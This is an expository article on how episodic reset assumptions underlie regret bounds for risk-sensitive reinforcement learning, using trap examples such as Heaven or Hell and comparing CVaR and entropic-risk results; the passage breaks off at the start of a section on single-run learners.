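# Irreversible mistakes and the reset assumptions behind regret bounds for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

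## What is a trap, and why does it defeat a learner that starts from ignorance?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by acting. The program, called the learner or agent, repeatedly takes an action, observes what happens, and receives a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible in an environment it does not know at the start. Theorists measure the loss from this ignorance as *regret*, the value the best policy would have obtained in the true environment minus the value the learner obtained. A regret bound is a theorem that caps regret across a class of environments. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, average regret per step goes to zero, and theorists call the learner no-regret.

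Most of these theorems need mistakes to be repairable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can make up for any error later, which a crashed car cannot do. Work on risk-sensitive learners, which take bad outcomes into account as well as the average, usually makes mistakes repairable through a *reset*, a return to the starting state regardless of what the learner did before. A fatal mistake then ruins only one *episode*, the steps between two resets, whereas without resets it can ruin the rest of the run.

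### A world with two states

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1 on each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly based on everything that has happened so far. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards.

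*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an MDP that must be close to the smallest in which something can go permanently wrong. It has two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a and b. The learner starts in s₁ and stays there as long as it takes a, receiving a reward of 1 per step. If it ever takes b, it moves to s₂ and stays there forever with a reward of 0, whatever it does.

Over 1,000 steps the best policy (always a) has a return of 1,000. Suppose a learner takes b on step 11 and earns no reward from that step on. Its return is 10 and its regret is 990. Over a million steps, the same mistake gives a regret of 999,990. Each additional step adds 1 to the regret, whatever the learner does from step 12 onwards. Kosoy defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, forces a linear lower bound on regret.

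A state can be bad without being a trap. If the learner could return from s₂ to s₁ in 50 steps, it would lose about 50 units of reward from the mistake, however long the run, and its average regret would still vanish.

Kosoy's formal version replaces the fixed number of steps with discounting. She weights a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, and multiplies the total by 1−γ so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then serves as the length of the run, or horizon. A learner that takes b immediately collects only the reward of its starting state, so its regret is γ. As the horizon lengthens, this regret tends to 1, not to 0 as the no-regret condition requires. In the same limit, the safe actions are exactly those that preserve the highest long-run value available from the current state.

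A learner that knew this MDP would never take b, but one that doesn't know it ordinarily finds out what b does by trying it. A learner that acts at random on one step in ten, and otherwise takes the action that has looked best, takes b on about one step in twenty. It therefore falls into s₂ after about 20 steps, and its expected return over 1,000 steps is about 19. Kosoy points out that algorithms with the usual episodic guarantees over sufficiently general classes also eventually enter every trap they meet.

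### Heaven or Hell

Kosoy shows that a more careful learner would not do better. In a second environment the labels are swapped, so that a leads to the trap and b is safe, and a learner that does not know the transition rule must have linear regret in at least one of the two environments. Plaut and colleagues use a slightly cleaner pair called "Heaven or Hell". The idea goes back at least to Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which has an example where the first output decides all future reward.

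In environment A, taking action 1 on the first step leads to a reward of 1 on every step, and taking action 2 leads to a reward of 0 on every step. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. Later actions have no effect in either environment.

- Before the first step the learner has observed nothing, so it takes action 1 with the same probability p in both environments.
- In A its expected return over T steps is pT. The best policy has T, so the learner's regret is (1−p)T.
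- In B its expected return is (1−p)T, so its regret is pT.
- The two regrets add up to T. The larger is therefore at least T/2, and average regret is at least 1/2 in the worse environment.

Over 1,000 steps that is about 500. A learner with p = 0.9 has a regret of 100 in A and 900 in B, and tossing a fair coin minimizes its regret in the worse case. More memory or computing power would not help. The first reward reveals which environment the learner is in, but it arrives only after the learner has made the irreversible choice.

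Learnability, the property that fails here, belongs to the learner's *hypothesis class*, the set of environments it considers possible. The post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the standard definition in discounted form: a class is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret tends to zero in every environment in the class as γ tends to 1. Either environment alone forms a learnable class, since a learner that considers only A possible takes action 1. The pair is not learnable, and neither is any larger class that contains it, such as the class of all MDPs. The post also has a theorem that a countable class is learnable whenever each of its finite subsets is, so any countable class that is not learnable has a finite subset that is not learnable. Its rule of thumb is that a class is learnable when no mistake made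 in a short time would do too much damage in any environment in the class. Bandit problems meet this condition because each action's results have the same distribution on every turn.

Assigning probabilities to the two environments does not restore the guarantee. With equal odds, expected regret is T/2 whatever p is. With odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A, a learner that takes action 1 has an expected regret of only 10 over 1,000 steps, but 10,000 over a million. Better odds reduce the constant, but expected regret still grows linearly with T. More generally, if a prior gives every environment in a countable class positive probability, per-step regret averaged over the prior vanishes exactly when it vanishes in each environment.

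Theorists still use the same construction to show that an assumption is necessary. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) proves a loss of at least T/4 when the best policy's Markov chain is not irreducible, meaning that some states cannot be reached from others under that policy. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves a milder result of this kind. If a learner without certain prior knowledge keeps its regret below T/2 in one environment, it must incur a start-up loss in another, though a better-informed learner could avoid that loss.

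### Two ways to score a risky return

The T/2 bound concerns expected return, which is the same for a certain 500 and a coin toss between 0 and 1,000. A risk-sensitive learner distinguishes them. Two standard ways to do this are conditional value at risk (CVaR) and entropic risk. To illustrate both, let X be a return that is 0 with probability 0.05, 50 with probability 0.15, and 100 with probability 0.80. Its mean is 87.5.

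CVaR at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. At τ = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of the 5% chance of 0 and 5 percentage points of the chance of 50, so the CVaR is 25. At τ = 0.05 it is 0, and at τ = 1 it is the mean. An equivalent formula, convenient in proofs, is the maximum of c − E[max(c − X, 0)]/τ over all numbers c. At τ = 0.1, the maximum is at c = 50, which gives 50 − 2.5/0.1 = 25. Outcomes above the chosen tail don't affect CVaR, so raising the top outcome from 100 to 1,000 leaves the CVaR at τ = 0.1 unchanged.

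Entropic risk is −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], where a larger β means more aversion to risk. With β = 0.05, the expectation inside the logarithm is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.082 + 0.80 × 0.0067, or about 0.068, and the entropic risk is about 53.9. The outcome 0 has a probability of only 0.05 but contributes nearly three-quarters of that expectation, because the exponential gives bad outcomes more weight. With β = 0.01, the entropic risk is 83.2, close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance (83.9). With β = 0.5, it is 6.0, not far from the worst case.

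The name of the field comes from the entropic measure. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) traces "risk-sensitive" to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson and notes that many authors still use the word as a synonym for entropic risk. The two measures also behave differently when the stakes change, as *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows in its comparison of risk measures. CVaR is coherent, which means it meets a set of conditions that includes scaling in proportion to the outcomes. Doubling every outcome above therefore doubles the CVaR at 0.1, to 50. Entropic risk is not coherent. At β = 0.01 the doubled return scores 154.4, less than twice the original 83.2, so a fixed β means more caution as the sums grow.

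### Ways out

No guarantee can be proved for a learner that considers both Heaven-or-Hell environments possible and has no other advantage, so every positive result either adds an assumption or changes the question.

Resets are the most familiar addition. Suppose the learner returns to the start every 10 steps. If its first action is wrong, it loses 10 units of reward in the first episode but then knows the right action for every later episode, so its total regret never exceeds 10. The same logic applies to larger problems, though they need more trials. For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, the algorithm UCB-VI keeps regret to the order of √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors and a lower-order term, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

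Other theorists keep the single run and assume that the MDP is *communicating*, meaning that the learner can get from every state to every other under some policy. After a mistake, the learner loses at most roughly the reward it misses on the way back, which is why the bounds include the diameter, a measure of how long that journey can take. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that an algorithm designed for a world without danger may fail catastrophically in a world that has some, whereas an algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often loses only a little on real noise. In Heaven or Hell the assumption is false, since the learner can't leave either place.

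A third body of work gives the learner prior knowledge of which actions are safe. Plaut and colleagues find that the learner usually knows either the exact safety constraint from the outset or one fully safe policy. Papers that assume a safe policy typically have resets as well. Assuming prior knowledge can be reasonable for a machine whose limits engineers understand. In Heaven or Hell, though, the entire problem is to find out which action is safe. Kosoy also worries that what people know about danger is often partly intuitive and hard to specify formally.

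Her answer is to let the learner ask an *advisor* or *mentor* to choose or demonstrate an action. In Heaven or Hell, the learner needs to ask only once if the advisor or mentor knows the right action. A learner that asks on every step has learned nothing useful, so Plaut and colleagues require that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps.

### Regret measured from the states the learner has reached

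The remaining option is to keep the environments as they are and change the benchmark. Ordinary regret compares the learner with a best policy that starts from the same state but follows its own trajectory. Several lines of work instead measure how much better the best policy could do from each state the learner actually reaches. A learner in Hell does well on this measure because no policy could do better from there.

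*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) defines regret after T steps as the sum of V\*(sₜ) − Vπ(sₜ) over steps t = 1 to T, where sₜ is the learner's state at step t, V\* is the best discounted value any policy could obtain from that state, and Vπ is the value the learner's own policy obtains from it. If the learner takes the wrong first action, V\* is 1/(1−γ) and Vπ is 0 at the first step, so with γ = 0.99 the gap is 100. At every later step the learner is in Hell, where both values are 0, so the gap is 0. Total regret therefore stays at 100 however many steps follow, and average regret per step goes to zero.

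He and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most of order √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than such factors. An algorithm can therefore have nearly the best possible guarantee under this measure and still spend almost its entire run in Hell. In a remark directly after the definition, they acknowledge that an agent that cannot restart may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, so the guarantee does not ensure a good policy. They regard this as a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

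In *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, where the learner is reset only once, at the start, Liu and Su (2020) describe a poor region and a rich region joined by a corridor of N states, where the learner loses one unit of reward in crossing each state. A learner with at most N steps left should stay in the poor region, but a comparison with the best infinitely long run would count this sensible choice as a mistake. Their γ-regret therefore compares the learner's rewards with (1−γ)V\* at the states it visits, where γ sets how much future rewards count. As γ tends to 1, this becomes average-reward regret, with the best long-run average taken from each visited state. Liu and Su note that existing analyses of average-reward regret all assume an MDP that is at least weakly communicating, in which the best long-run average is the same from every state. Under that assumption, it hardly matters which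 state the benchmark is computed from, but it does matter when there are traps.

Kosoy identifies the same move in some episodic work that has no true reset. In that work, the comparison policy acts optimally in the current episode but inherits the results of the learner's actions in all earlier episodes. A learner that enters a trap therefore loses one episode's reward, and in later episodes it is compared with a policy that is also in the trap. The table applies each measure to a learner that took the wrong first action in Heaven or Hell and has run for 1,000 steps.

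| Measure | Score after 1,000 steps | Grows with the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Regret against the best policy from the start | 1,000 | Yes, in proportion |
| Discounted regret at visited states, γ = 0.99 (He and colleagues) | 100 | No |
| γ-regret (Liu and Su) | 1 | No |
| Regret with past episodes as given, 10-step episodes (described by Kosoy) | 10 | No |

The last three rows differ only in scale. For example, Liu and Su's figure is He and colleagues' figure multiplied by 1−γ.

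A related idea comes from research on agents that must cope with any computable environment. Hutter showed that no single system can do well in both heaven and hell. In the same paper, he then looked for a weaker standard and compared his agent's outputs with those of an informed agent *on the history that his own agent had produced*. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) based its definitions of optimality on this kind of comparison. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the gap between the best value from the current history and the policy's own value tends to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of those gaps tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally." Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that deliberately walked into an inescapable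 "hell" would count as optimal, and they think this is unavoidable for learning algorithms wherever some states have no way back.

Even this standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments when the discount function is computable. Their result does not cover randomised policies, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one, called Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal for agents with a bounded horizon.

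An asymptotically optimal agent must keep exploring, because some untried course of action might be better. Cohen and colleagues prove that if no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) had made the point informally in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, writing that such an agent can't leave any trap untried, since there could be treasure inside.

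Leike and colleagues also proved that any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the discount function is reasonably well behaved and the environment meets a condition they call recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for t−1 steps, another follows the best, and both act optimally afterward. Recoverability requires the difference between their expected values to shrink to zero as t grows. In Heaven or Hell, the difference is 1, the largest possible, at every step after the first. Without recoverability, even the policy that is optimal for discounted reward can have linear regret, because it may give up reward in the distant future for a gain now.

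## How do episodic resets enter the regret bounds for risk-sensitive learners?

Before each of its K episodes of H steps, a risk-sensitive learner picks a policy using what it saw in the earlier ones. Theorists then bound the quantity

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ρ(X\*) − ρ(Xₖ)], with the sum running over k = 1 to K.

Here ρ is a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk, X\* is the return of one episode under the best policy according to ρ, and Xₖ is the return of one episode under the policy the learner picked for episode k. Regret depends on the policy picked rather than the return it happens to produce, so a policy with a 1% chance of ruin adds the same amount to regret whether or not the ruin happens.

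Risk aversion affects only how the loss within each episode is measured. Regret then adds these losses across episodes, as it would for a risk-neutral learner. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, the loss in an episode of H steps can't exceed H. The first lemma in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) states that under entropic risk, regret over K episodes lies between 0 and KH, however risk-averse the learner is. Even a fatal mistake therefore adds at most H to the regret.

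Suppose an episode returns 1 normally and 0 after ruin, and a policy has a 1% chance of ruin. Ruin makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the policy's CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 0.8, which sums to 80 over 100 episodes. Applying CVaR once to the total return of all 100 episodes instead gives about 96.6, because the worst 5% of runs contain three or more ruins. If ruin were permanent, so that every later episode also returned 0, the CVaR of the total return would be about 2. The episodic formula gives 80 in both cases because it computes each policy's CVaR from the start state.

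### Optimism

Most algorithms with such bounds explore by *optimism*, treating every action as about as good as the evidence still allows. The algorithm counts how often it has tried each action in each state, estimates from those trials how good the action is, and adds a bonus that shrinks like 1/√N after N trials. It then takes the action with the highest total. In the algorithms of Fei and colleagues, an untried action at step h starts with a value of H − h + 1, the total reward if every remaining step gave the maximum reward.

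Suppose an episode has 10 steps left and a familiar action brings 9 units of reward. The learner takes an untried action instead because its score is 10. If that action leads to ruin, the learner loses the episode but has observed what the action does.

Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build the optimism into the model of the environment by adding an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward on every step. When the learner is unsure what an action does, they shift probability from the observed next states to the imaginary one. A rarely tried action then seems likely to lead to permanent reward.

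A risk-averse learner can still favour little-tried actions because its objective is averse to only one kind of uncertainty. Fei and colleagues separate the randomness of the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) from the learner's ignorance about the environment (epistemic uncertainty). The risk measure penalises aleatoric uncertainty, while the bonus rewards epistemic uncertainty because the learner can reduce its ignorance about an action only by trying it. For entropic risk, the algorithm estimates E[exp(−βX)], which is small when returns are good, so for a risk-averse learner Fei and colleagues subtract the bonus instead of adding it, which makes a little-tried action look better than its record.

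### Where the proofs rely on the reset

Fei and colleagues for entropic risk, and Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, for CVaR, follow roughly the same outline:

- Thanks to the bonus, the algorithm's estimate of the best achievable value is very probably no lower than the truth. An episode's regret is then at most this estimate minus the true value of the policy the learner played.
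- The proof splits that difference into errors at the individual steps of the episode, each about the size of the bonus there. Nothing remains after step H, because the value of the state after the last step is zero by definition.
- The learner runs the policy from the start state, so the states it visits are a fair sample of the states where the errors count. The proof can therefore replace expected errors with the bonuses at the states and actions the learner actually met.
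- Every visit makes the next bonus at that place smaller. With 50 state-action pairs and 10,000 episodes, the sum of 1/√N at a given step is largest when each pair gets 200 visits, and it then comes to about 1,340. In general it is at most 2√(SAK), which is where the square root of K comes from.

The reset matters in the second and third steps. Giving the future after step H a value of zero makes sense only if no action in the episode can cause harm after it ends. Suppose one action on the last step gives a reward of 0.9 and another gives 1 but wrecks the machine. The best episodic policy wrecks the machine every time, and a learner that follows it has no regret.

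The third step requires the learner to be back at the start whenever it tries a new policy. The 2020 paper of Fei and colleagues and *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (Liang and Luo, 2022) let the environment choose the first state of each episode arbitrarily. Read literally, that includes an environment that starts each episode where the last one ended. The inequality would still hold, but only against the benchmark that Kosoy identified in episodic work without a true reset, under which a trapped learner has no further regret. The bound is informative about fatal mistakes only if each episode starts from the original state. That is the case in the paper of Wang and colleagues and in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which both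 fix a single start state for all episodes.

### Entropic risk and the price of rare events

The two papers by Fei and colleagues and the one by Liang and Luo all concern entropic risk. Their risk parameter has the opposite sign from the one used above, so a negative value means risk aversion. Their upper bounds include the parameter only as an absolute value, written here as β.

The 2020 bounds grow like √K but include a factor exponential in βH². This factor arises in the second step of the proof, where errors pass back through the episode. The logarithm and exponential in the risk measure can magnify an error by e^(βH) each time it passes back one step, so over H steps it can grow by a factor of e^(βH²).

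Fei and colleagues showed a year later that most of this exponential growth came from the method of proof. Their new proof removes a factor of e^(βH²) by working with exponentials of the values rather than the values themselves. They explain that, in the risk-seeking case, an error then grows at each step by a factor of only e^(βr), where r is the reward at that step. Since r is at most 1, the error grows by at most e^(βH) over the whole episode. The final bound has the factor (e^(βH) − 1)/(βH). With β = 0.1 and H = 10, this factor is about 1.7, while the removed factor is about 22,000.

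The new algorithms also change the bonus, and the change depends directly on the reset. In the older algorithms, the bonus has the same multiplier at every step of the episode. In the new ones, the multiplier falls as the episode goes on, from e^(βH) − 1 at the first step to e^β − 1 at the last in the risk-seeking case. Because the reset follows the last step, a wrong estimate there can affect only one more reward, so the learner needs a smaller bonus to keep exploring.

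The remaining regret bound is still large for a strongly risk-averse learner. It is informative only once it drops below KH, the regret of a learner that loses everything in every episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes this takes under the better of the two 2021 bounds is HSA times the square of the factor. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, that is about 1,500 episodes at βH = 1 and about 2.4 billion at βH = 10. Until then, the theorem does not rule out ruin in every episode.

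In 2020, Fei and colleagues gave a lower bound with a factor of (e^(βH/2) − 1)/β and concluded that any algorithm with √K regret must have such an exponential factor in its regret. According to Liang and Luo, the proof contains errors. They prove a replacement bound with e^(βH/6), but only for a risk-seeking learner. Even for that learner, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. At βH = 10, the upper bound contains e^(βH) − 1, about 22,000, while the lower bound contains e^(βH/6) − 1, about 4.3.

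A small calculation suggests that a risk-averse learner cannot avoid an exponential factor in its regret either. Suppose that β = 1 and H = 10, and that an unfamiliar action always returns 10 in one environment, but in another returns 0 with probability e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and 10 otherwise. Its entropic risk is 10 in the first environment and 9.31 in the second. A familiar action always returns 9.65, so the learner should take the unfamiliar action in the first environment and avoid it in the second. It can tell that it is in the second only by experiencing a return of 0, and even if it tries the action in 22,000 episodes there, it has a 37% chance of never seeing one.

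### CVaR and the budget that starts afresh

Bastani and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for CVaR, as one case of a class of objectives that are weighted averages of the quantiles of an episode's return. For CVaR at level τ, the weight falls evenly on the worst fraction τ. The bound contains the steepest slope of the cumulative weighting function, which is 1/τ for CVaR, because an error in the estimated distribution of returns can change the objective by up to that multiple. The existing lower bound for expected return, which belongs to the class, already shows that √K is the right rate. The reset enters through the starting distribution, because every policy, including the best one, is evaluated on episodes that start with a fresh draw from it.

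With CVaR, the right action can depend on how much reward the learner has already collected. With entropic risk, the learner only needs to know its current state, because a policy that is best for the whole episode is also best from every later step it can reach, as Liang and Luo show. Wang and colleagues handle CVaR with the formula given earlier, in which CVaR is the maximum of c − E[max(c − X, 0)]/τ over all numbers c. The learner picks a c at the start of the episode as its budget, subtracts each reward from it, and chooses each action based on the current state and the remaining budget.

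A learner can therefore act differently after a poor start to an episode than after a good one. But at the next reset it picks a new budget based on its latest estimates of the environment, and the rewards it missed in earlier episodes do not count against that budget. Two learners with the same estimates will treat the next gamble the same way, even if one has been ruined fifty times in a row and the other never has.

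Wang and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Their general regret bound is of order √(SAK)/τ, which improves on that of Bastani and colleagues by a factor of S√H. If every policy's return has a continuous distribution with a density above some positive minimum, their bound improves to √(SAK/τ). This matches their lower bound, which holds for τ below 1/2. The lower bound uses pairs of actions with similar return distributions but very different CVaRs. For example, suppose an action returns 0 in ruin and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 0 if ruin has probability 0.05, but 0.2 if ruin has probability 0.04. Distinguishing these probabilities takes about 500 trials, and the learner may lose 0.2 in each.

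### Risk aversion at every step

Another approach applies the risk measure again at each step of the episode. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the risk measure of the next state's value. Du and colleagues proposed this for CVaR in 2022 under the name Iterated CVaR and proved upper and lower bounds that match in the number of episodes. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) extends the approach to a family of measures that includes the mean, entropic risk and CVaR.

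An *optimized certainty equivalent* values an uncertain income X using a utility function u. If a person consumes an amount λ now and leaves X − λ for later, the present value is λ + E[u(X − λ)]. The optimized certainty equivalent is the largest such value over all λ. It equals the mean of X when u is a straight line, and CVaR when u is zero for positive inputs and has slope 1/τ for negative ones.

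The repeated version can be far more cautious than the ordinary one. Imagine a machine with a backup, where the main part fails with probability 0.05, the backup then also fails with probability 0.05, and only a double failure ruins the episode. Ruin has a probability of 0.0025, so the ordinary CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 0.95. The iterated version first looks at the state after the main part has failed. From there ruin has a 5% chance, so the value is 0. It then looks at the start, from which that worthless state also has a 5% chance, and the value is again 0. (For entropic risk, the two versions agree.)

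Yet this extra caution stops at the end of the episode. Xu and colleagues set the value after step H to zero in their recursion, start every episode in the same state, and again define regret as a sum over episodes. They prove that their algorithm's regret depends optimally on the numbers of episodes and actions, up to logarithmic factors.

Xu and colleagues use a bonus at step h that is proportional to the absolute value of u(−(H − h)). For CVaR this is (H − h)/τ, so at τ = 0.05 the bonus is 20 times as large as for a learner that optimizes only the mean, and it takes 400 times as many trials to shrink to the same size. They note that, in their algorithm, a more risk-averse agent needs a larger bonus to encourage exploration.

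### Risk aversion about the whole run

*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) applies the risk measure to the total regret over all K episodes. Within each episode, the objective is just expected return. The environment is drawn from a prior, and the CVaR of total regret is its average in the worst fraction τ of cases, counting both the draw of the environment and randomness during the run. The paper studies how small the best algorithm can make this CVaR under the least favourable prior.

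The upper bound follows from an existing algorithm, UCBVI-BF, which keeps regret below some level B in every environment with probability at least 1 − δ. Otherwise regret is at most KH, so the CVaR is at most B + KHδ/τ. Setting δ = τ/(KH) makes the last term equal to 1 and raises B only through a logarithm. Extreme caution about the run as a whole therefore raises the regret bound relatively little. If τ falls from 0.05 to 0.005, the lower bound rises by a little over half, whereas √(1/τ) more than triples.

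B already relies on resets, as the example behind the lower bound shows. Every episode starts in a state x, and the first action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 on each remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives 0. The learner cannot leave either state until the episode ends. One action reaches the good state with probability 1/2 + ε, and all the others reach it with probability 1/2. This is a random version of Heaven or Hell, played K times. Even the best policy ends up in the bad state almost half the time, and the learner finds the better action by visiting both states repeatedly. With 5 actions, 10,000 episodes, 10 steps after the first action and τ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 580, equal to the full reward from 58 episodes. The lower-bound example from Fei and colleagues also has two inescapable states, one with reward and one without.

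The table collects the bounds, leaving out constants, lower-order terms and logarithms other than log(1/τ).

| Work | Risk measure | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues, 2020 | Entropic, on an episode's return | (e^(3βH²) − 1)/(βH²) · √(H⁵SAK) | (e^(βH/2) − 1)/β · √(HK), proof disputed |
| Fei and colleagues, 2021 | Entropic, on an episode's return | (e^(βH) − 1)/(βH) · √(H³SAK) | None new |
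| Liang and Luo | Entropic, on an episode's return | (e^(βH) − 1)/β · H√(S²AK) | (e^(βH/6) − 1)/β · √(HSAK), risk-seeking only |
| Bastani and colleagues | CVaR, on an episode's return | √(H³S³AK)/τ | √K, from expected return |
| Wang and colleagues | CVaR, on an episode's return scaled to [0, 1] | √(SAK)/τ, or √(SAK/τ) for continuous returns | √(SAK/τ) |
| Bongole and colleagues | CVaR, on total regret | H√(SAK) · log(1/τ) | H√(AK log(1/τ)), three states |

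### How many ruined episodes a bound permits

Wang and colleagues write that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration. How much safety this provides depends on the size of their regret bound, which is √(SAK/τ) with constants and logarithms dropped. For 10 states (S), 5 actions (A), 10,000 episodes (K) and τ = 0.05, that is about 3,162.

Suppose that the best policy always returns 1 and that ruin returns 0. Each episode that is certain to end in ruin then adds 1 to regret, so the bound permits about 3,162 such episodes, nearly a third of the run. Over a million episodes, it would permit about 31,600, or 3%. The share of ruinous episodes falls, as a no-regret guarantee requires, but their number grows tenfold.

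Most risky policies do not bring certain ruin. If a policy has ruin probability p, its CVaR is 1 − p/τ when p < τ and 0 otherwise. Its regret per episode is therefore min(1, p/τ), a formula that Bongole and colleagues also prove as a lemma about losses. The next table shows how long a learner could keep using such a policy before its total regret exceeds 3,162.

| Ruin probability p | Regret per episode | Episodes permitted | Expected ruins |
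|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,162 | 3,162 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3,162 | 1,581 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 3,162 | 158 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | All 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | All 10,000 | 10 |

For a learner that maximizes only the mean, a policy with ruin probability p = 0.05 adds only 0.05 to regret per episode, but under CVaR at τ = 0.05 it adds as much as certain ruin. As long as the learner keeps to policies with p no greater than τ, the bound limits expected ruins to τ times 3,162, or about 158. At smaller p it permits fewer ruins but never excludes them. CVaR does not distinguish between policies whose p exceeds τ.

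The figure of 3,162 also makes the theory look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues prove the rate √(SAK/τ) only for continuous returns, and here the return is either 0 or 1. Their general rate, √(SAK)/τ, gives about 14,142, which is more than the number of episodes, so it does not limit the regret until the learner has played about 20,000. They leave open whether the better rate holds without the continuity assumption. It does hold for bandits, where an episode is a single choice, and a bandit with 50 actions gives the same 3,162. But the bound for continuous returns also multiplies the rate by 12e, about 33, and by a logarithm of at least 13, which takes it past a million.

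A bound covers the worst environment, and an algorithm may do much better in an easy one. In about the easiest bandit problem possible, one action always returns 1 and the other, the ruinous one, always returns 0. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues, which achieves the optimal rate, scores each action by its observed CVaR plus a bonus of √(2L/(τN)) + L/(τN), where N is the action's number of trials and L is a logarithm, about 12.9 for 10,000 episodes and a 5% chance of failure. It tries the ruinous action whenever that action's bonus exceeds the other action's score. The two are equal after about 670 trials of the ruinous action, compared with about 45 when τ = 1, which makes the learner indifferent to risk.

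The risk-averse version thus takes the action that is certain to cause ruin roughly 15 times as often over 10,000 episodes. The action has always returned 0, but the learner's confidence bounds must allow for the possibility that those returns were bad luck. When τ is small, a slight error in the estimated chance of a bad outcome greatly changes CVaR. A reset after each ruin lets the learner continue through the extra trials.

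## What happens to a risk-sensitive guarantee when there is only one run?

A learner that never gets a reset has only one episode. The episodic theorems still cover it formally, with K = 1 and an episode length H equal to the length of the run, T. For the CVaR bound of Wang and colleagues, with the same numbers as before (10 states, 5 actions and τ = 0.05), the rate √(SAK/τ) is √(50/0.05), or about 32. Returns here lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 1 even if ruin is certain, and a cap of 32 excludes nothing. Other numbers wouldn't make the bound informative, because S and A are at least 1 and τ is at most 1, so the rate can't fall below 1 when K = 1. The matching lower bound doesn't apply, because it requires at least √(S(A − 1)/(8τ)) episodes, which is 10 in this example.

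The algorithms themselves fail for the simpler reason that they learn only from earlier episodes, and there are none before the first. Xu and colleagues' algorithm, for example, starts every visit count at zero and keeps its first policy fixed until the first reset, so without a reset it never uses anything it has observed.

The entropic bounds deteriorate much faster. At β = 0.1, the factor (e^(βH) − 1)/(βH) grows from 1.7 for an episode of 10 steps to about 3 × 10⁴¹ for a run of 1,000 steps. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) traces the hardness of entropic learning to the exponential amplification of rewards, and takes the largest return achievable in one episode as the natural scale of the problem. An engineer can keep that return small by resetting often, but in a single run it is the largest return achievable over the agent's whole lifetime.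 The lower bound of Liang and Luo again requires a number of episodes roughly exponential in β times the horizon.

A recent bound for risk aversion at every step has the same defect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) judge an action by drawing a small batch of N possible next states and, in one version, counting only the worst of them. Their regret bound contains the factor N^(H−1), which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for the smallest batch, N = 2, and a run of H = 100 steps. They also assume a generative model, a simulator that can produce several next states from the same state and action. A learner with this simulator can try the fatal action without dying, which helps it more than a reset at the end of each episode would.

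None of this proves that learning in one run is impossible, since a better algorithm or proof might exist. Proving impossibility requires an example in which every learner fails.

### Heaven or Hell with an aversion to risk

In Heaven or Hell, the right first action is 1 in environment A and 2 in environment B. A risk-neutral learner can limit its expected regret to T/2 in either environment by choosing its first action with a coin toss. The results below, for risk-averse learners that take action 1 with probability p, are short derivations from the definitions, not published theorems.

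Consider CVaR first, with regret as a share of T.

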